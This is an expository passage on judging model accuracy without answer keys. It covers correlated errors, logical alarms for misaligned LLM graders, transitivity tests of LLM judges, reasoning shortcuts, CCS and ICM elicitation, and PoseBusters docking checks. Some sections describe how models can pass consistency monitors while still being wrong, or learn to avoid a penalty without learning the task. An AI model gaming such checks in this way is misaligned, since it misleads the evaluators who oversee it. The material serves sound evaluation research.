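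### Difficulty and shared training

For the same model, consistency can be a strong sign of correctness on one set of questions and a sign of error on a harder set. Suppose a model always answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, picks at random on 20, and always gives a popular wrong answer to the other 10. It is consistent on 80 questions and right on 70 of them, or 88%, while only about 5 of its 20 random picks are right. Without the 70 questions it always gets right, all its consistent answers are wrong, but about a quarter of its random picks are still right.

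Under Yang's rule, by contrast, the logical score is more reliable on harder tasks. The two need not conflict, because the logical score compares predictions with facts from outside the model. Yang and Bu's task was also hard in a different sense: it was hard for pathologists, whereas Mehta's hard questions are those that the models usually got wrong.

Difficulty also makes different models fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each get 90% of the hardest tenth of questions wrong and 1% of the rest, so each has an error rate of about 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1% of questions, but they are both wrong on about 8%. In the finance study, the two models were both wrong in 282 of 4,264 comparable cases, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent.

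Difficulty alone doesn't explain why models choose the same wrong answer. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 GPQA questions and chose the same option on 10 of them. Their general preferences among the options would produce only about five matches. Similar training data could give models from different companies the same misconceptions, though the answer key may be wrong for some of these questions.

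In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the votes didn't show which. (Without an answer key, an evaluator wouldn't know which model was best either.)

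Language models may keep giving consistent wrong answers even as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with shared characteristics. One possible reason is that accurate models make few random mistakes, so most of their remaining errors are on questions with a plausible wrong answer.

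### What disagreement can prove

The limits for one model that contradicts itself also apply to two models that contradict each other. If they disagree on *d* yes-or-no cases, they have made at least *d* errors between them, but if they agree on every case, they could both be right on all, some or none of them. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds on this asymmetry with a method that considers every possible answer key and rules out the accuracies that don't fit the models' answers.

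An example with three models comes from Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*. Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo each judged whether 281 answers to arithmetic problems, all by another model, were right or wrong. Claude and Mistral disagreed on 149 answers, Claude and GPT-4 on 114, and Mistral and GPT-4 on 209. If *C*, *M* and *G* are their numbers of errors, then:

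- *C* + *M* ≥ 149
- *C* + *G* ≥ 114
- *M* + *G* ≥ 209

Adding these up counts each error at most twice, so the three models made at least 472/2 = 236 errors in their 843 verdicts. The known answers show that they made 372. The lower limit leaves out every error in the 15 cases where all three models were wrong, and it counts only one of the two errors in each of the 91 cases where two were wrong.

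The models' totals can also prove that they don't all meet a chosen standard. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues required each grader to recognise more than half of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones. Mistral called only 27 answers wrong, so it can meet the standard only if at most 53 were wrong. GPT-4 called only 47 answers right, so it can meet the standard only if at most 93 were right and at least 188 were wrong. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one of the two graders fails the standard, whatever the answer key.

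The proof doesn't show which model failed, but both did, since Mistral recognised 11% of the wrong answers and GPT-4 recognised 48% of the right ones. The same test on Claude and GPT-4 raises no alarm because some answer keys would let both pass, but either model could still have failed.

A majority vote would have misled the evaluator here:

| Grader | Verdicts that matched the majority | Verdicts that were correct |
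|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 69% | 83% |
| Mistral Large | 57% | 25% |

Claude agreed with the majority most often, but GPT-4 was much more accurate. The majority was right only 62% of the time, mainly because Claude and Mistral often accepted the same wrong answers.

The method also works with more than two possible verdicts. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel applied it to two graders, GPT-4 and the team that created the benchmark. Both had compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and could prefer either answer or call a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel calculated that no answer key would let both graders exceed 46% accuracy on all three verdicts. This shows only that no answer key fits the standard. One grader may be poor, or the pairs may have no correct verdict, a possibility Yang raises about tumour outlines.

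### From limits to estimates

To estimate each model's accuracy, and not just limit it, an evaluator has to make assumptions. The simplest are that the models' errors are independent and that each model is equally accurate on both kinds of case. If two models have accuracies *p* and *q* and agree on a share *a* of the cases, then

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) = 2*a* − 1.

Three models give three such equations, enough to solve for the three models' accuracies. For the arithmetic graders, the equations give 58% for Claude, 30% for Mistral and 112% for GPT-4. No model can be right 112% of the time, so at least one assumption is false. GPT-4 was indeed much better at recognising wrong answers (89%) than right ones (48%). Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues criticise an earlier method by Emmanouil Platanios for ignoring such differences.

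The equations also have a second solution, with every accuracy *p* replaced by 1 − *p*, because the models would agree just as often if they all reversed every verdict. The evaluator must therefore assume that most of the models do better than chance, which their agreement can't confirm.

In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added knowledge of how categories relate. They worked with programs that sort noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal", and used two kinds of rule: two categories can exclude each other, so a phrase that names a city shouldn't also name an animal, or one category can contain another, so every cat is an animal.

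These rules can expose errors that checking for agreement would miss. Suppose two programs label "whale" as not an animal, while two others classify it as a mammal. The programs in each pair agree, but every mammal is an animal, so one of the pairs must be wrong. Rules can also break the tie between the two solutions. "Granite" is neither a city nor an animal, and reversing both verdicts would make it both, which would violate the first rule.

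Platanios and colleagues estimate the true categories and the programs' error rates together to decide which program is at fault. If a program labels a phrase a city but the other evidence suggests it is an animal, the program's estimated error rate rises, and its later labels get less weight. On four real datasets, the estimated accuracies were within a few percentage points of the true ones.

The method still assumes that programs are more likely to be right when they agree, and it mildly favors believing them. If all the programs share a mistake that breaks no rule, such as calling the same village a city, the estimates will be too high. The rules can also have exceptions. For example, "Buffalo" names both a city and an animal. The method can therefore treat a rule as soft, giving it less weight.

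### Testing AI judges by their preferences

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and checking those judges against human verdicts is expensive. A common substitute is to check whether a judge's preferences are transitive. A judge that prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and at least one of the three verdicts is wrong, provided that the answers have a true order of quality. Because of that condition, a cycle doesn't always show an error. A judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for tone.

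Passing the transitivity test is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. A judge that picks at random produces a cycle in only a quarter of triples on average, so the test has to cover many triples to catch it. Even then, the test can't detect a bias that the judge applies every time, such as a preference for the longer answer, because it never produces a cycle.

Consistent LLM judges still seem to be better judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) introduced SAGE, which tests whether a judge's preferences are stable and transitive without using human labels. The paper reports that SAGE scores correlate highly with results on the labelled benchmarks LLMBar and RewardBench2. It also reports substantial inconsistency in human judgements, so a gap between SAGE and human labels doesn't always mean that SAGE is wrong.

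*Who can we trust?* (2026) estimated the reliability of each judge on a panel from the judges' verdicts. Judges with lower estimated reliability had more cycles, with a correlation of 0.90. Both measures come from the judges' own verdicts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with human verdicts would be.

Removing contradictions helps less reliably, as it did with forecasts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on summaries of 30 documents by eight systems. For one judge, two-thirds of the documents had at least one cycle in the fluency comparisons. The study then removed the cycles in the coherence comparisons by reversing as few verdicts as it could. The repaired rankings agreed with human scores better than a count of wins did for only one of the four judges. Most cycles came from a few documents, so removing them hardly changed the overall ranking,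 but the cycles did show which documents a person should check.

Changing how a judge reaches its verdicts may work better than correcting them afterwards. *TrustJudge* (2025) did this without retraining the judges and reduced transitivity violations among sets of five answers by 11 to 37 percentage points. Accuracy on human-checked comparisons stayed the same or improved.

When AI judges make correlated errors, adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine such judges was worth only two independent ones. The formula for patches from the same slide gives this result when the correlation between the judges' errors is about 0.44. A tenth judge with the same correlation would raise the number of effective votes only from 2.00 to about 2.03.

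## Ways to satisfy the rules and still be wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes seven of the ten consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues used.

### Trivial predictors as controls

Many rules have a simple strategy that satisfies them without any knowledge of the case. A second rule often exposes it.

| Rule | Trivial predictor that passes | Check that it fails |
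|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Always answer 50% | A times "B given A" equals "A and B" |
| Density never falls with depth | Predict 9°C everywhere, every day | The lake must warm up when the weather heats it |
| No bacteria lie outside the polygons | Mark nothing | Mark the known bacteria |
| Mirrored chess boards get equal ratings | Rate every position a draw | Rate a checkmate in one move as a win |
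| A judge's preferences form no cycles | Always prefer the longer answer | Padding an answer shouldn't improve its rank |

Evaluators can run such predictors through their own test and report the scores beside the real models' scores. In the 100-pixel example, the model's averaged score of 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because a blank output got 65%. The model earned 13 of the 20 points available above the blank output's score.

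Penalising vague answers rules out a forecaster who always says 50%, but not one who guesses confidently. A program that tosses a coin for each event and answers 100% for heads and 0% for tails is as consistent as a perfect forecaster. People can also be consistent and wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. The labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were correct on the test examples and 53.8% on the training examples, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

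A forecaster can also be knowledgeable and coherent but wrong because the world has changed. If it learned from wet decades, it might give every day in a dry decade a 30% chance of rain and a 70% chance of no rain, when rain falls on 15% of days. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) separates this failure from incoherence because the remedies differ. Making the forecasts agree with one another wouldn't fix the error, and only a comparison with recent weather would reveal it.

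### Right answers from misread digits

Some image models use a neural network to read the symbols or objects in an image and a fixed program to work out the answer from them, so the answer always follows the rule built into the program. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses how such models can take a "reasoning shortcut", in which the network misreads the image but the program still gets the right answer.

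Suppose a network receives pictures of two digits, each 0 or 1, and the rule is that the answer is "yes" if the digits differ. Developers train the network on pictures and answers, without labels for the digits. All three readings below give the right answer for every picture.

| Picture | Answer | Correct reading | Flipped reading | Merged reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | No | 00 | 11 | 00 |
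| 01 | Yes | 01 | 10 | 01 |
| 10 | Yes | 10 | 01 | 01 |
| 11 | No | 11 | 00 | 00 |

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, count the readings that give the right answers. The network could read each of the four pictures in four ways, which makes 4⁴ = 256 combinations. To get the answers right, it only has to read equal digits as equal and different digits as different. That leaves two options per picture, or 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and 15 of them are wrong. If the network must read each digit separately, and in the same way on both sides, only the correct reading and the flipped one remain.

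Sums can be ambiguous too. Suppose the training set has two examples: pictures of 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and pictures of 3 and 2 with the answer 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of the four digits satisfy both sums, and 59 of them are wrong. One wrong reading swaps 4 and 5 and takes 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out all 59, because the first fixes 5, the second then fixes 3, and the original examples fix 4 and 2.

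More training examples don't always prevent these errors. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians will still stop at all the right times, even if the training data include every combination of lights and pedestrians. In their simplified version, the network reports whether it sees a green light, a red light and a pedestrian. Only one of the eight combinations means "go", and the other seven all mean "stop". If the network can confuse those seven with one another in any way, it can label them in 7⁷ = 823,543 ways that always produce the right action, and only one of those ways is correct. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such errors, called reasoning shortcuts, to symmetries like the one between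 pedestrians and red lights, where swapping two symbols leaves the rule unchanged.

Mistaking pedestrians for red lights does no harm as long as the car only has to obey the original rule. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive at pedestrians. The car's explanations would also be wrong, since it would report a red light when it stopped for a person.

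Marconato and colleagues list many benchmarks on which networks have learned shortcuts, but they note that it is hard to tell how common the problem is in real applications. Abductive learning, which Yang and colleagues drew on in their work on stomach bacteria, is open to the same shortcuts. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), networks that are only penalized for breaking a rule, as the lake models were, are open to them too.

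Developers can look for shortcuts before training by counting the readings that fit both the rule and the data. The program countrss estimates this number for larger problems. After training, developers can compare several networks that give equally good answers. If they disagree about the digits, at least one has learned a shortcut, but agreement doesn't rule shortcuts out because the networks may all have learned the same one.

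The surest remedy is to label some of the digits or objects directly. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) proves that, in general, the final answers alone can't identify the correct reading. Making the network redraw the picture from its reading takes less effort. This rules out the merged reading, because it gives 01 and 10 the same description, but not the flipped reading, from which a network can still redraw every picture perfectly. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes using prototypes, which are typical examples of each symbol.

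### What a model "knows"

Language models sometimes give answers that conflict with information they contain, for example by repeating a popular misconception. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to recover that information from a model's internal activity by using consistency instead of correct answers.

The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs both through the model and records the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally. It then subtracts the average for each ending so that the words "Yes" and "No" don't dominate. Finally, it trains a probe, a simple formula that converts the activations into a probability that the text is true. If *p* is the probability for the "yes" text and *q* the one for the "no" text, training minimises

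(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that answers 50% to everything.

| *p* for "cats are mammals" | *q* for "cats aren't mammals" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
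| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same total, although one probe is right about cats and the other is wrong. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any pattern of yes-or-no answers can achieve the lowest possible total. For example, a probe could set *p* to 1 and *q* to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the rest. Both terms would then be zero for every question. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such patterns, and the formula gives the correct one the same total as all the others.

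The proof shows that wrong probes can score perfectly, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A probe can only use simple combinations of activations, and truth might be the easiest pattern to pick up. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS learns in practice. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and repeated each test with 50 random starting points. With ordinary prompts, the probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The team then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

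In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from an expert called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In a third test, the prompt only described Alice's general views, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the examples those views affected.

The consistency rule may have contributed little to CCS's original successes. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most, doesn't use the rule. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis that found PCA 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' own experiments. Both methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes whether a statement is true.

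Evaluators can repeat the "Banana" test without knowing any correct answers, because they know where they inserted the words. If a probe follows a randomly inserted word, it isn't tracking the truth. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a feature nobody thought to insert could still mislead the probe.

### Maximising internal coherence

Wen and colleagues tried to avoid this weakness with internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which looks for a whole set of labels that fit together. A set scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others, and it loses points for breaking simple rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. The score is

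α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance. The program starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck.

The paper's illustration has four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to label them true or false, and the rule that opposite statements can't share a label leaves four. The model's own predictions then favour the one that prefers honesty and correct code. The rules therefore play a small part, and Wen and colleagues attribute most of the method's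 success to mutual predictability, a form of self-consistency.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of CCS probes and of Llama models trained on labels from different sources.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better reply (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
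| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | |

ICM beat ordinary human labelling on Alpaca, but the reference labels came from one person per example and were not a perfect answer key. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

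ICM fails when nothing leads the model to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can also settle on a trivial solution, such as labeling everything "true", which makes each label easy to predict from the rest. Without the rule against contradictions, this almost always happened on Alpaca.

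In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM's results. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Someone who needs ICM couldn't know to stop at the peak, because they have no correct answers to measure accuracy against. Much simpler methods also came close to the reported scores. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it several correctly labelled ones.

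They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA gave away some of the answers. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and all the replies listed for it have the same correct label. The rule required the program to label them all true or all false. If the model correctly labelled one obviously wrong reply, it got the others right as well. A rule derived from the answer key isn't independent knowledge and won't be available for new questions.

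Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, then made the tasks harder in ways that real ones often are. In place of ICM, they tested a method of similar accuracy that needs less compute and feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. They also tested CCS, PCA and several others. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen maths solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

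The methods also did poorly on rare cases. The team trained them to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones, using sets of examples in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. No method that learned from those examples had more than a 75% chance of ranking a malicious command as more suspicious than a safe one. The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on maths. Combining several methods helped only partly.

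*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the mixed record: maximising coherence works when the original model already closely approximates the process that generated the data. The coherence score can't show whether the model meets this condition. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), models given ICM's labels as examples answered survey questions more consistently than models given the correct labels. The ICM models were also accurate, but the comparison shows that the most accurate labels don't always produce the most consistent answers.

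### Possible poses in the wrong place

Many drugs work by fitting into a protein. Docking programs predict the position and shape the drug molecule takes there, which is called its pose. The usual test compares the predicted pose with one determined by X-ray crystallography. A prediction counts as accurate if the root-mean-square distance between matching atoms is at most 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres).

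*PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) added a test of whether the predicted pose is physically possible. It checks, among other things, that bonds have plausible lengths, that rings that should be flat are flat, and that the molecule doesn't overlap the protein. Apart from confirming that the docking program docked the right molecule, these checks don't need the true pose.

The tests covered two classical programs, Gold and AutoDock Vina, and five neural networks. The first test set had 85 well-known structures, many of which were in the networks' training data. The second had 308 structures published since 2021, none of which were in that data.

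| Program | Accurate, known structures | Accurate and valid, known structures | Accurate and valid, new structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock (neural) | 72% | 47% | 12% |
| Gold (classical) | 67% | 64% | 55% |
| TankBind (neural) | 59% | 6% | Almost none |
| AutoDock Vina (classical) | 58% | 56% | 58% |
| Uni-Mol (neural) | 45% | 12% | Almost none |

DiffDock was the most accurate program on the known structures, but about a third of its accurate poses failed the physical checks. Nine in ten of TankBind's accurate poses failed them, and very few of the classical programs' did.

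A pose can count as accurate and be physically impossible, because the standard for accuracy is loose. A single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long, so a pose can be within 2 Å of the truth and still have a badly stretched bond. The physical checks found errors that the comparison with the correct answer had missed.

The opposite failure is a pose that is valid but misplaced. A program could put a realistic shape of the molecule in any hollow of the protein large enough to hold it. The pose would pass every check, even if the drug binds on the other side of the protein. On the new structures, DiffDock produced more valid poses than the other neural networks, but few of its poses were within 2 Å of the true pose.

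Repairing a pose doesn't necessarily put it in the right place either. Buttenschoen and colleagues adjusted the poses with a standard program that moves atoms to reduce the molecule's energy. Many of the networks' poses became valid, and one of Uni-Mol's moved closer to the true pose, from 2.0 Å away to 1.1 Å. But a Vina pose that had passed every check moved further away, from 1.9 Å to 2.2 Å, so it no longer counted as accurate. DiffDock still did worse than the classical programs after these repairs.

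Neural networks have since overtaken them on this benchmark. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 placed about 76% of the molecules in a larger version of the new set within 2 Å, though in 4.4% of its predictions part of the molecule was a mirror image of the real one. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues reported in 2025 that AlphaFold 3 and similar models were much less accurate on structures unlike those in their training data. Validity checks can't measure that drop in accuracy, because unfamiliar proteins also have hollows where a molecule can fit without touching anything.

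### Training on the rules and holding some back

A rule is most informative about a model whose developers haven't used the rule to build it. The model from earlier gave 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the rule caught 60 of the errors. If developers train the model until it never breaks the rule, the training may correct those 60 answers and leave 140 errors. Or it may replace them with 60 different wrong answers that the rule doesn't catch, leaving all 200. Every answer passes in both cases, so passing no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The *Helicobacter* comparison was circular for a similar reason.

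Choosing between finished models by how often they break a rule has the same effect, but milder. If 20 equally accurate models each break a rule in 6% of cases on average, and each is tested on its own 1,000 cases, the best of them will typically show about 46 violations instead of 60 by luck. Testing on fresh cases would reveal this, but it wouldn't reveal that a model has learned to make errors the rule can't detect.

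An evaluator can find such errors by setting some rules aside before training and using them only at the end. In the example with pictures of two digits, training on whether the digits differ leaves 15 possible wrong readings. The evaluator then applies a new rule, that the answer is "yes" only if both digits are 1. The flipped reading fails because it turns 00 into 11. In total, 12 wrong readings fail and three survive, all of which misread 01 or 10. Both rules give the same answer for 01 and 10, so checking against them can't reveal that a reading confuses the two. A rule that depends on the order of the digits, such as that 10 is a larger number than 01, would expose the remaining three.

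A rule held back from training to test a model has to be independent of the rules used in training. If a lake model is trained never to predict that density falls from one metre of depth to the next, testing whether the bottom water is at least as dense as the surface water adds nothing, because the second rule follows from the first. Conservation of heat is a better choice. If training nearly eliminates density violations but leaves heat violations unchanged, the model has probably learned to avoid a penalty without learning much else about lakes.

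Matthew Masters and colleagues ran a test of this kind on AlphaFold 3 and similar models in 2025. In the part of a protein that holds a small molecule called ATP, they replaced the amino acids with glycine, the smallest one, which removes most of the contacts that keep ATP in place. The models still tended to put ATP in the same spot. This suggests that the models had memorised where ATP usually goes in such proteins, which no check on the original protein could have revealed.

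Once developers choose models by their results on a held-back rule, that rule becomes another training rule. Independent rules are limited in number, so an evaluator should use them sparingly and also keep a labelled sample.

### When the rule is wrong

Until the early 1980s, most doctors believed that bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that *Helicobacter pylori* lives in the stomach and causes ulcers. An evaluator who had turned the earlier belief into a rule would have counted every correct detection of the bacterium as an error.

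Most mistaken rules hold in nearly all cases. A model that correctly predicts an exception violates the rule, so the better a model is, the larger the share of its violations that are correct predictions. In the table, the rule has 100 exceptions in 10,000 cases, and both models predict all 100 correctly.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that break the rule | 1,000 | 50 |
| Correct predictions that break the rule | 100 | 100 |
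| Share of violations that are correct | 9% | 67% |

An evaluator could reasonably ignore the exceptions to the rule when testing the weak model. But most of the strong model's predictions that the rule flags are correct, and training the model to obey the rule would make it worse on those cases.

Testing a rule on cases with known answers can show that it is bad before anyone uses it. Buttenschoen and colleagues cite a study in which 81 of 305 high-quality crystal structures had atoms closer together than they should be. A strict rule against overlap would have rejected 27% of these correct answers, so PoseBusters allows some overlap. Its limits for bond lengths and angles are also loose enough that almost every crystal structure in the two test sets passes. An earlier study had proposed rejecting any molecule with more than seven times the normal energy, but about 5% of known structures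 exceed that limit. PoseBusters raised it to 100 times, so it misses more bad poses.

The new structures pass at a high rate partly because of how the team chose them. At one step they discarded every structure whose quality report listed overlapping atoms, which reduced the number of proteins from 1,706 to 1,256. This removed 26% of the proteins, close to the 27% in the earlier study. Some of the overlaps may be errors in the crystal structures, since researchers fit the atoms to blurred measurements. Others may be real, and a program that predicted them correctly could fail the check.

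A prediction can break a rule and still be correct, so violations need review before they count as errors. Suppose model A breaks a rule 200 times and model B breaks it 150 times. Experts review them all and find that 80 of A's violations and 15 of B's were correct predictions. That leaves A with 120 confirmed errors and B with 135, which reverses their order. If there are too many violations to review, experts can estimate each model's errors from a random sample of its violations.

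Like the experts who label a sample, the reviewers need evidence other than the rule. A doctor in 1975 who reviewed a detection of stomach bacteria would probably have called it contamination. Growing the bacteria in a laboratory would have been a better test. Mixing the violations with predictions that passed, and hiding which are which, also helps keep reviewers from starting with the assumption that the model is wrong.

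On review, the evaluator can also find that the fault lies elsewhere, such as in a mislabelled slide, a broken thermometer or two forecasting questions with different deadlines. If the evaluator finds a real exception to the rule, they should narrow the rule and rescore all the models, not just the one whose predictions led to the review.
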